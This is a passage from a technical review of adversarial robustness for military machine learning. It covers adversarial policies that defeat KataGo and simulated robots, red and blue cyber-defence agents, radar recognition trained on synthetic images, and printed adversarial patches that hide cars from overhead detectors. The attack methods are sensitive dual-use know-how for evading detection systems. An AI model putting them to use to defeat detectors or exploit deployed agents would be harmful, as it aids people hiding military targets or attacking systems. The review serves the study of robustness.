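3. Freeze the protagonist, run new trials and adjust the adversary to lower that same reward.
4. Go back to step 2.

If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could memorise its pushes. The developers also have to choose a maximum force, which limits the adversary as $\varepsilon$ does in adversarial training for images. If the maximum is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, while a very strong adversary makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

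The team tested the method on five standard tasks in a physics simulator, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a pole balanced on a cart. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starts, with and without an adversary. The adversaries learned sensible tactics, as the pole-balancing task shows. If the cart stood still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. If the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to catch it.

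Then the team changed the robots' mass and friction without training the policies further. When friction differed from its training value, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward and the adversarially trained ones lost less. The adversarially trained policies also did better when the mass changed. The team varied mass and friction together on two tasks, the hopper and a running robot called HalfCheetah, and the adversarially trained policies earned more reward for most combinations.

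Adversarial training caused almost no loss of performance in normal conditions, unlike in image classification. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 7 per cent more than the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent more on the walker, and about 1 per cent less on the hopper and a swimming robot. The ordinary policies had trained with a single mass and a single friction value, so the comparison does not show whether a learned adversary works better than domain randomisation, which is simpler. All the tests took place in simulation.

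A stable solution to the game is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that at least one exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. However, finding one can be prohibitively difficult because the reward of deep neural policies has such an irregular shape, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, add that the zero-sum form can make training unstable and the agent too cautious. They do not require the adversary's reward to be the exact opposite of the protagonist's, so that the adversary produces conditions that are hard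 but still solvable. Training became more stable in their tests on simulated robots and motorway merging.

### Cycles and pools of opponents

Training against the latest opponent can lead to a cycle. Suppose the road forks in a wood, and the drone has time to watch only one exit. If drivers always go left, the drone learns to watch the left exit. The next generation of drivers learns to go right, so the drone switches to the right exit, and the drivers return to the left. Each new drone policy always catches the drivers it trained against but never catches the next generation, and after four rounds of training both sides are back where they started.

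At the equilibrium, both sides choose between the exits at random with equal odds, and the drone catches half the vehicles whatever the driver does. A policy's exploitability is how much worse than the equilibrium result it does against the opponent that does best against it. A drone that always watches the left exit has an exploitability of 50 percentage points, even though its score in training was perfect.

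Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The opponent improves at the same pace as the agent, so the two stay roughly equal in strength, and nobody has to write an opponent by hand. But the copies play like the agent, so it gets little practice against strategies they don't try.

A common remedy is to keep old opponents. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), a civilian study in which the adversary falsifies sensor readings, uses the simplest version. At the start of each training episode, the program picks an adversary at random from all the earlier ones. A more elaborate method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), calculates what mixture of opponents to train against. For the drone, it would play every stored drone policy against every stored driver policy, enter the average scores in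 a table and solve the table for its equilibrium. It would then train a new policy for each side against the other side's equilibrium mixture and add it to that side's pool. In the fork example, once each side's pool contains "left" and "right", the mixture is half and half, no new policy can improve on it, and the cycle ends.

League training adds agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes main agents that train against themselves and the whole pool, one group of exploiters that trains against all previous agents, and another that trains only against the main agents.

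In *PoolFlip* (2025), a study of cyber defence, defenders trained against one hand-written attacker in a simulated network typically failed against others. Learning to beat each attacker in turn caused abrupt changes of strategy, so the study adapted PSRO to train against a mixture of attackers. Such a mixture still contains only strategies that people wrote or that training produced.

### Simulated robots that win lying down

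An attacker who cannot edit the drone's camera image can still choose what the camera sees. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested whether behaviour alone could defeat an agent trained by self-play. Their victims were simulated robots that another team had trained for at least 680 million time steps against old versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

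In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to make the runner fail.

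To find the cause, the team hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then lost more often to a normal blocker, in 78 per cent of games, but beat the adversary in 99 per cent. The adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw of its body.

Results in the other contests were less consistent. In the sumo contest, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two other victims, less than the best normal opponents did. It was also much less successful when the wrestlers had simple four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim.

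Further training against one adversary cut that adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced this loss. The team then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. But they could no longer win just by looking strange and had to lie where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that many more rounds of training might help.

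The approach is harder to apply to teammates, such as two drones that share a search, because an adversary playing the teammate can always ruin the result by doing nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this problem in a simulated coin-collecting game, where an ordinary adversary collected no coins and every victim scored zero. The paper restricts the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with at least one possible partner. One such adversary revealed that its victim relied on the two agents always passing each other clockwise, a weakness that developers could correct.

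### The attack on KataGo

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were less skilled than people, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play, and its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end processor. Before each move, it uses its network to search possible continuations. With a few thousand search steps per move, it is much stronger than any human player.

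The team trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run the copy's network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters. An untrained adversary would lose every game and learn little, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing. It tricked KataGo into passing when the rules gave the adversary more points. The team then added a rule that forbade early passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

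The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired KataGo and produced a second adversary, trained with 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Against the original version, it won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 steps and 36 of 50 games at 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture, so an operator watching this figure would often have had no warning until then.

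The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, where no opponent could exploit the program, but KataGo's actual training did not reach one.

Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A team member who plays Go at expert level learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer assistance, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games. An enemy could similarly practise on a published model and use the strategy it learned against a secret one.

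### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer began to repair the program in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions containing the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version with just 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games at 4,096 steps.

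Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The adversary played in 18 per cent of KataGo's training games. The other defence was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

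| Program under attack | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Same | "Gift" | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
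| Same | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. This was a new kind of mistake, and training the adversary that exposed it took 6 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. But it lost again when the shape of the ring changed in small ways that a human player would handle easily. The transformer also failed, which suggests that KataGo's type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that meets only opponents that reason as it does has little reason to explore.

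Training KataGo against adversaries did increase the resources needed to attack it. After nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, well above the level needed for superhuman play, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The protection from longer search may not carry over to a small drone, which has to choose an action many times a second and cannot search for long.

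Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. A faster way to find weaknesses would therefore help defenders too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for many different situations in which an agent fails and doesn't need to train an adversary. Tseng and colleagues also suggest PSRO and defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

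KataGo's high average strength did not make it strong against an opponent trained to exploit it. Go should have been an easy case for defenders, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, and a perfect player would not have to trade normal strength for robustness. But Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attackers also played a very large number of practice games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. An enemy could do something similar with a captured drone if they could extract its network and build a simulator around it.

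### Attackers and defenders in military research

Defence researchers train a red agent to attack and a blue agent to defend, together, in simulated computer networks. Miles's *AI vs. AI* summarises British work of this kind. Blue agents may have to run on isolated military systems where nobody can retrain them, so they would be as fixed as the KataGo copy. They must therefore learn to handle unfamiliar attackers before deployment.

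The British company BAE Systems built a defence similar to PSRO. It trains successive generations of red and blue agents, computes the equilibrium between them and uses the resulting weights to choose among several blue policies. To measure exploitability, the researchers trained a new red agent against the finished defence and recorded how much more reward it got than the existing red agents. This figure fell from 39.5 to −12.5 in one simulated network. In a second, which used a different type of red agent and a different scoring scale, it fell from 0.019 to 0.004.

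Miles treats a value of zero or less as the desired result, because the new red agent has found nothing better. But under this definition true exploitability can't be negative, since red could always keep its old tactics and lose nothing. A score of −12.5 means the new agent did worse than the existing agents, so its training missed attacks at least as good as theirs. The defence may well have improved, but a stronger search could still find a way through, as one did against KataGo.

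The red agents resembled real attackers in some ways. The offensive security team at BT, a British telecoms company, helped to design their strategies, such as taking the fastest or the stealthiest path to a target. The developers wrote these strategies into the rewards. Each agent started with one compromised device and could look for other devices, inspect them for weaknesses and try to take them over. The agents reached their targets in networks of ten devices, far fewer than a large organisation has. Miles does not compare the agents' behaviour with records of real intrusions.

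Another part of the programme tried to close the gap between simulation and real software. Its simulator, CAESAR, models the red agent's actions on Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security, and the blue agent's on a commercial defence product. Agents train in it more than 1,000 times faster than in a real system. The team has transferred agents from the simulator to an emulated network, where the actual tools run on rented cloud computers. This is a harder test than simulation, but it did not involve a real enemy.

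Other studies have similar limits. *Adversarial agent learning for cybersecurity* tests every trained attacker against every trained defender in two simulators. This shows whether a defender can beat attackers other than the one it trained with, but all the attackers still come from the study's own algorithms. A NATO symposium in May 2025 also covered training cyber defenders with several learning agents, and robustness against adversaries remained an open problem.

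Self-play has an extra limitation in air combat because both copies of the agent usually fly the same aircraft. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) lists robustness in unequal contests and transfer to real aircraft among the persistent problems. An agent can beat a skilled pilot in a simulator, as one did in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, and still have a weakness like that of KataGo, which also beat professionals. To look for such a weakness, testers would have to freeze the agent and train an adversary against it, preferably in a different aircraft.

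## Experiments from synthetic to measured sensor data

The drone's vehicle detector learned mostly from simulated pictures, so its developers need to know how such a network performs on real ones. Radar is a good test case because there is a public set of real radar images of military vehicles, and a second set pairs some of those images with simulated versions. Radar researchers call the real images "measured" and the simulated ones "synthetic".

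### MSTAR and SAMPLE

A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image. "Synthetic" refers to the antenna, because combining echoes from along a flight path can produce the effect of an antenna far longer than any aircraft could carry. The radar works at night and through cloud. In the image, a vehicle's metal plates and corners that face the radar appear as bright points, the vehicle casts a dark shadow, and the ground has a speckled texture called clutter.

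MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images, dates from the 1990s. It shows ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a bulldozer, from almost every direction. In the usual test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal, then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99 per cent of these correctly.

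The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), it contains about 1,300 pairs of vehicle images, each with one measured and one synthetic image of the same vehicle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains how the team repeatedly adjusted its 3D vehicle models until their doors, hatches and equipment matched photographs from the original radar collection. The radar's wavelength is about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch in the wrong position can change the echo. The simulated ground was much cruder, a flat, slightly rough surface without rocks or plants.

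Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, describe how a simulator called Salsa, from the French company Scalian, makes an image:

1. Take a 3D model made of flat facets and give each facet a material that reflects radar to a known degree.
2. Choose a viewing direction, send rays towards the model and follow each one through up to five bounces off the hull and the ground.
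3. Compute the strength and phase of each returning wave and add it to the matching cell of the image.
4. Blur the result to the resolution of the real radar and add the radar's noise.

To save time, the program calculates the echoes from one point on the flight path instead of simulating every pulse. It therefore leaves out some effects of the radar's movement, such as shadows that change during the pass.

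### From all measured images to none

Synthetic images work well as a supplement to measured ones. Raeker (2023) found that adding them to measured MSTAR images could cut the number of measured images required by more than half, with no loss of accuracy. Adding them also helped when measured images were plentiful.

Accuracy drops sharply when there are no measured training images. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on SAMPLE's synthetic images and tested them on the measured ones. Ordinary training gave 64 per cent accuracy. The team raised this to 91 per cent by adding noise to the images, using dropout and softening the labels so that the network became less confident. Averaging several networks brought the best results to almost 95 per cent.

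Those scores depended on SAMPLE's careful matching. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, tried the same methods with 3D models from the internet, one for each vehicle type. Their simulated bulldozer was 30 centimetres too long and had its blade in the wrong position, and their T-72 had its turret at the wrong angle and lacked a fuel barrel. On MSTAR's measured images, ordinary training scored 24 per cent. The recipe that had reached 91 per cent on SAMPLE scored 20 per cent, about twice the rate of random guessing. All the training runs converged normally, so developers without measured images would have had no sign of the problem.

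SAMPLE also made the task easier by aligning the images. Its makers shifted each measured image until the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the matching synthetic image, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues used the unshifted images and added other versions of the T-72 and BMP-2. The best score on SAMPLE then fell from 91 to 49 per cent.

### Which methods raised accuracy

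Camus and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by combining domain randomisation with adversarial training. For every training image, they drew new values for the radar's resolution and noise, the brightness and texture of the ground, and the vehicle's position. They also erased half the brightest points on the vehicle to vary its appearance. The table shows how accuracy on MSTAR rose as they added each method to the ones above it.

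| Method added | Accuracy on measured images (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on synthetic images | 19.3–23.5 |
| Random shifts of the vehicle's position | 25.5–43.1 |
| Randomised radar, ground and vehicle echoes | 50.5 |
| Adversarial training | 66.7 |
| Larger network | 73.4 |
| Average of ten networks | 74.2 |
| Average over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3 |

The ranges in the first two rows show the effect of different levels of ground brightness in the simulation.

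Adversarial training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, even though the test images had not been adversarially altered. A plausible reason is that it discourages reliance on weak features, many of which may be artifacts of the simulator. The training used the one-step fast gradient sign method, which worked better than projected gradient descent. Since one-step training can leave a network open to stronger attacks, the gain in transfer is not evidence that the network would withstand an enemy's attacks.

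Better simulation brought further gains. Camus, Houssay and colleagues compared Salsa with MOCEM, the simulator from the 2022 study, using the same 3D models and training. MOCEM searches each 3D model for shapes known to return strong echoes, such as two plates that meet at a right angle, while Salsa traces rays without looking for particular shapes. Networks trained on MOCEM images reached 80.6 per cent on MSTAR, those trained on Salsa images 86.4 per cent, and those trained on both 87.9 per cent.

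The ground matters a lot in the simulation because radar waves bounce between it and the hull, so the same tank looks different on tarmac and on rough earth. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, measured this effect by changing only the ground in their simulation. Networks scored 77.9 per cent on MSTAR when the simulation left out bounces between vehicle and ground, 79.4 per cent with perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3 and 86.4 per cent with nine kinds of rough ground. The score for flat ground is close to MOCEM's, so the treatment of the ground may explain part of the difference between the two simulators.

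A developer would not normally know which kind of ground the enemy will park on. Training on all nine kinds together gave 86.5 per cent, as good as training on the best single kind, and averaging five networks raised this to 87 per cent. Faster computing made the experiment practical. In 2022, the team needed two weeks on two ordinary computers to make 21,600 synthetic images, whereas Salsa made the same number in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

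### Domain adaptation and shared data

Domain adaptation has produced higher scores for radar, but it uses measured images. In one version, a network learns to retouch synthetic images until a second network can't distinguish them from measured ones. Two teams scored almost 95 per cent this way, according to a 2025 paper by Camus and colleagues, while an earlier retouching method scored 55 per cent. Camus and colleagues had also shown that these retouching networks fail on vehicle types missing from their training. They would therefore help an armed force least with vehicles it has never imaged, which are the ones it most needs to simulate.

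DAIS, a US-UK research programme, designed its adversarial domain adaptation method for coalitions, where one partner can supply labelled data, such as images, that another lacks.

The neural networks in the DAIS intrusion-detection tests had at most 64 neurons in a layer. An MSTAR-sized image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 values, so radar would probably need a much larger network. DAIS gives no accuracy figures, so we can't compare its gain over fine-tuning with the gains in the radar studies.

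### Sonar

Sonar forms images from sound and has the same shortage of data. In *Utility of Modeling and Simulation in Data Starved Scenarios*, Park, Williams and colleagues warn that simulated sonar images are often too clean to be good training data because they lack the noise, interference, distortion and position errors of real ones. They added such flaws to their simulation and trained networks to distinguish simulated from measured images. If a network can do this easily, the simulated images still contain some cue that real ones lack, although that cue may be unrelated to the objects on the seabed.

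Realistic flaws in the training images can't help if the real images are too poor to show the object. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, reports that a recognition model for coastal sonar images failed because the sensor data was poor. Vasankari argues that the supply and quality of data limit military AI more than algorithms do. The radar results only partly support this, since better training methods tripled accuracy on MSTAR without any new measurements. But MSTAR's images are clear enough for networks to reach 99 per cent accuracy when they train on measured data, so researchers using it didn't face the sonar model's problem.

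### Tuning on the test images

Researchers can train a network without measured data and still let measured data influence their results, for example when they choose how bright to make the simulated ground. In the 2022 study, a network trained with random shifts but no other randomisation scored 43 per cent when the simulated ground was about as bright as MSTAR's and 26 per cent at the worst level. A team that tried several levels and reported the best score could gain up to 17 points over the worst level by using test images that a real project wouldn't have.

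Domain randomisation removed that choice, but others remain. In the 2026 study, Camus and colleagues chose the number of rays in the simulator partly by comparing scores on MSTAR, though the scores differed little across the finer settings. All three of their papers also used the same measured test set, so some of the improvement from 75 to 88 per cent may be specific to that set. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists this as a major weakness of MSTAR research in general, because everyone knows the test images in advance, and proposes a benchmark with secret labels.

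The 2025 paper also describes a second study with different vehicles, a different radar and different viewing angles. The people who made the synthetic images and trained the networks for this study never saw the test images. The paper reports similar results, which would be hard to explain by tuning to MSTAR, but it gives no accuracy figures for this study, and nobody outside the team can check it.

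### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

Networks trained on measured images can score well on MSTAR more easily because the ground around a vehicle can reveal which vehicle it is. Each vehicle stood in the same place for the training and test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time.

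Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks use the ground when the vehicle is also visible. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and computed each region's Shapley value. This is the change in the network's score for the correct answer when that region is put back, averaged over every order of putting back the three regions. The ground's share of the total ranged from 27 to 50 per cent across eight networks.

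One clue to a vehicle's class was its contrast with the ground, which differed between classes but was nearly the same in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues gave every class a similar contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, though the larger networks still used its texture. All the sites were flat grassland, but the plants' height and water content can change the echo.

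This shortcut inflates the 99 per cent result for measured training data. A network trained only on synthetic images cannot have learned which vehicle stood in which part of MSTAR's field, so its 87 per cent has to come from the vehicle and its shadow, or from chance resemblances. Adding a few measured images could bring the shortcut back, so some of the benefit Raeker found from mixing the two kinds of data might disappear in a new location.

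Newer data have the same problem. ATRNet-STAR contains about 97,000 images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. On its standard test, Shaya got 63 per cent accuracy with the vehicles removed, when guessing would give 2.5 per cent. The test splits the images at random, so nearly identical views of a vehicle can end up in both the training and test sets. That probably helps a network recognise backgrounds as well as vehicles.

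Shaya also trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory site, an urban area and woodland. Accuracy was 97 per cent on new images from the training scenes and 23 per cent in the new scenes. Removing everything outside an 80-by-80-pixel square around the vehicle raised the second figure only to 31 per cent. This small gain may understate the background's effect, because a typical vehicle's bounding box measured 45 by 45 pixels. About two-thirds of the square was therefore still ground, and the images still contained the echoes that bounce between hull and ground.

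Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, and an ordinary network pretrained on photographs both scored 99.1 per cent on complete MSTAR images. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X was 6 points more accurate than the ordinary network, which means it had learned more from the ground. In the new scenes, it scored 17 per cent, compared with 23 for the ordinary network. ATRNet-STAR reports the opposite ranking with different training settings, so neither network is clearly better, but both failed in new scenes.

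Networks trained on synthetic data might handle new places better, because developers can vary the simulated ground freely. Camus and colleagues trained networks on one kind of simulated ground and tested them on other kinds, and accuracy fell by almost 4 points on average. Networks trained on all nine kinds avoided most of that loss and averaged 93.6 per cent. However, these test images were synthetic too. Researchers can't confirm the result with MSTAR, because its images come from a single grass field, and a real factory site has walls and parked cars that none of the nine grounds included.

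### New vehicles, new angles and camouflage

Even with measured training data, MSTAR's usual test makes recognition look easier than it would be in the field. Banas (2023) found the images at 17 and 15 degrees so similar that training on one set and testing on the other gives overly optimistic results. The two sets also contain the same individual vehicles with the same equipment.

Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on others with different equipment. Accuracy on T-72 images fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and on BMP-2 images from 80 to 68 per cent. Their network trained on synthetic images scored 77 and 80 per cent respectively on all versions of the two vehicles, although it had seen just one 3D model of each. They are cautious about generalising from two vehicle types, and the synthetic-trained network was also newer and larger. Still, simulation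 may be no worse a starting point when the only measured images show one particular tank.

Similar vehicles remain difficult to tell apart. In the 2025 study, networks trained on both simulators mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for the older T-62. Counting the two tanks as one class raises overall accuracy from 88 to 92 per cent. That may be enough for a commander who only needs to know that a tank is there, but not for one who must distinguish a T-72 from a similar friendly tank.

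The viewing angles in the training data matter as much as the vehicles. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles and tested them at others, always with the same number of training images. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the images over more angles did not help unless one of those angles was close to the test angle. Simulation is well suited to filling such gaps, since a program can render a missile launcher from any angle once someone has built a 3D model of it.

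Adding training images at the test angle for only some vehicles can reduce accuracy on the rest. When most classes had such images and a few did not, Shaya found that accuracy on those few was 9 per cent at a 45-degree gap, compared with 22 per cent when no class had them. The network assigned most images of those few to classes it had seen from that angle. An army that trains on measured images of its own tanks and synthetic images of the enemy's could see a similar effect, with enemy tanks labelled as friendly. Shaya used only measured data, so this is a risk to test for and not a known result.

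Like the CIFAR-10 tests, all these tests require the network to choose from a fixed list, so a network trained only on MSTAR's ten vehicles will label a tractor as one of them. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the remaining public MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE so that researchers can check how networks respond to vehicle types they were not trained on.

The synthetic-to-measured tests on MSTAR did not examine camouflage. Their nearest equivalent was the random removal of bright points during training, which could prepare a network for a missing fuel barrel or a folded antenna. A net over the whole vehicle might weaken many echoes and add others, and branches cut from nearby trees would make the vehicle look more like its surroundings. Camus and colleagues plan to add trees and bushes to their simulated scenes and to vary the turrets, fuel tanks and materials of their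 vehicles. Developers cannot check whether such simulations are close enough to reality until someone also measures real vehicles under nets.

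## Tests of adversarial attacks with physical objects

A vehicle crew has to print or paint an adversarial pattern to use it, and cannot control the distance or angle from which a drone photographs it. The digital-to-physical gap is the effectiveness an attack loses when the pattern is transferred from a digital file to a real object.

### What happens to a pattern outdoors

A camera captures less detail from farther away. Suppose the drone's camera records images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. It captures about 55 pixels per metre of ground from 30 metres up, and about 14 from 120 metres. A coloured block 10 centimetres wide shrinks from more than five pixels across to little more than one, and its colour blends with its neighbours'. A pattern built from such blocks stops working, although the network may still recognise the vehicle by its outline.

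Viewing angle and lighting also change how a pattern looks. A flat sheet on a vehicle's roof looks half as tall from 30 degrees above the horizon as from directly overhead, and it cannot be seen from ground level. Sunlight can wash out bright colours, and a tree's shadow can divide the pattern.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and the camera then changes the colours again. It corrects for the tint of the light, sharpens edges and compresses the picture, and cameras differ in how they do this. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, cite work by Wei and colleagues, who found that an attack's reliability varied strongly between cameras.

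Attackers can prepare for these changes in simulation. Athalye and colleagues proposed searching for the pattern that does the most damage on average over many simulated conditions. In the notation of the earlier sections, the search is for

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where each $t$ is a random change of size, rotation, brightness or contrast drawn from a range $T$. This is domain randomisation on the attacker's side.

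Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's score by 0.9 in the right light and by 0.1 in four other conditions, while a second lowers it by 0.5 in all five. A search that uses a single picture taken in the right light selects the first pattern, which would usually fail outdoors. A search that averages over the five conditions selects the second, because it lowers the score by 0.5 on average and the first by only 0.26. As with domain randomisation for policies, a range $T$ that is too narrow or too wide weakens the result.

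### Printed patterns seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first field tests with overhead images. They fine-tuned YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find cars from above, and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They printed some patterns on sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof of a car, and others on long strips laid on the ground around it.

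The detector scores each possible object from 0 to 1 for whether anything is there. The table shows how far the patterns lowered that score. The printed column lists separate results for different cars and conditions.

| Setting | Computed pattern, digital (%) | Random pattern, digital (%) | Computed pattern, printed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m, on the roof | 71 | 29 | 66 to 80 |
| Side street, 40 m, around the car | 81 | 22 | 25 and 57 |
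| Car park, 60 m, on the roof | 88 | 51 | 25, 49 and 79 |

The roof patterns lost none of their effect when printed and tested on the side street, but they lost much of it on two of the three cars in the car park. If a detector reports everything that scores above 0.5, a car that starts at 0.9 is still detected after its score drops by 25 per cent, while a drop of 49 per cent puts it just below the threshold.

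Strips on the ground around the car were more effective than a sheet on its roof in digital tests, but less effective on the street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips have to line up with the car, so small errors in placement or changes of viewpoint weaken them, whereas the sheet moves with the car. Defenders relying only on digital tests would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat.

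The field test had no printed random pattern for comparison. This omission matters most in the car park, where the printed patterns lowered the score by 51 per cent on average, the same amount as a random pattern did in digital tests. Some of the effect may therefore come from covering the roof rather than from the pattern's design.

The test also used only three cars, and the car park footage with patterns lasted about 43 seconds. The team had prepared each pattern using hundreds of photographs of the same place from the same height. A crew that expects a drone from any direction would not have such photographs.

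Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of the experiment. On clean images, their detector scored 56 per cent in mean average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds objects and avoids false alarms. Computed roof patterns cut this to 6 per cent and random ones to 20 per cent. The fall from random patterns was therefore about 70 per cent as large as the fall from computed ones, although Woo and Lee attribute the latter mainly to the computed design. For the physical setting, they cite the figures of Du and colleagues, so the two papers report only one field test.

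Both teams also added rain, snow and fog to the simulated conditions and concluded, from the average fall in the detector's score, that this did not help the attacker. But when measured by mean average precision, Woo and Lee's weather-trained patterns were slightly stronger in every comparison. For example, with roof patterns in clear conditions, the detector's mean average precision was 4 per cent when the patterns were trained with weather and 6 per cent when they were not. It is therefore unclear whether simulating weather helps an attacker.

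### Scale models and camouflage-like patterns

Full-size tests need vehicles, large prints and permission to fly, so some researchers use toy cars. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covers a whole car with a pattern. The study first uses driving-simulator images of the car from 1,440 viewing directions, at eight heights and every second degree around it. It then uses photographs of 1:24 scale models with the pattern printed on them, taken from various angles and distances.

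A 1:24 scale model of a car seen from 2.5 metres fills as much of the picture as a real car seen from 60 metres. Researchers can therefore use scale models to test many angles cheaply with a real printer and a real camera. But the light passes through 2.5 metres of indoor or garden air instead of 60 metres of haze, and a one-millimetre misprint on the model corresponds to 2.4 centimetres on the car. Success with a scale model is therefore stronger evidence than success in an image file, but weaker than the car park test.

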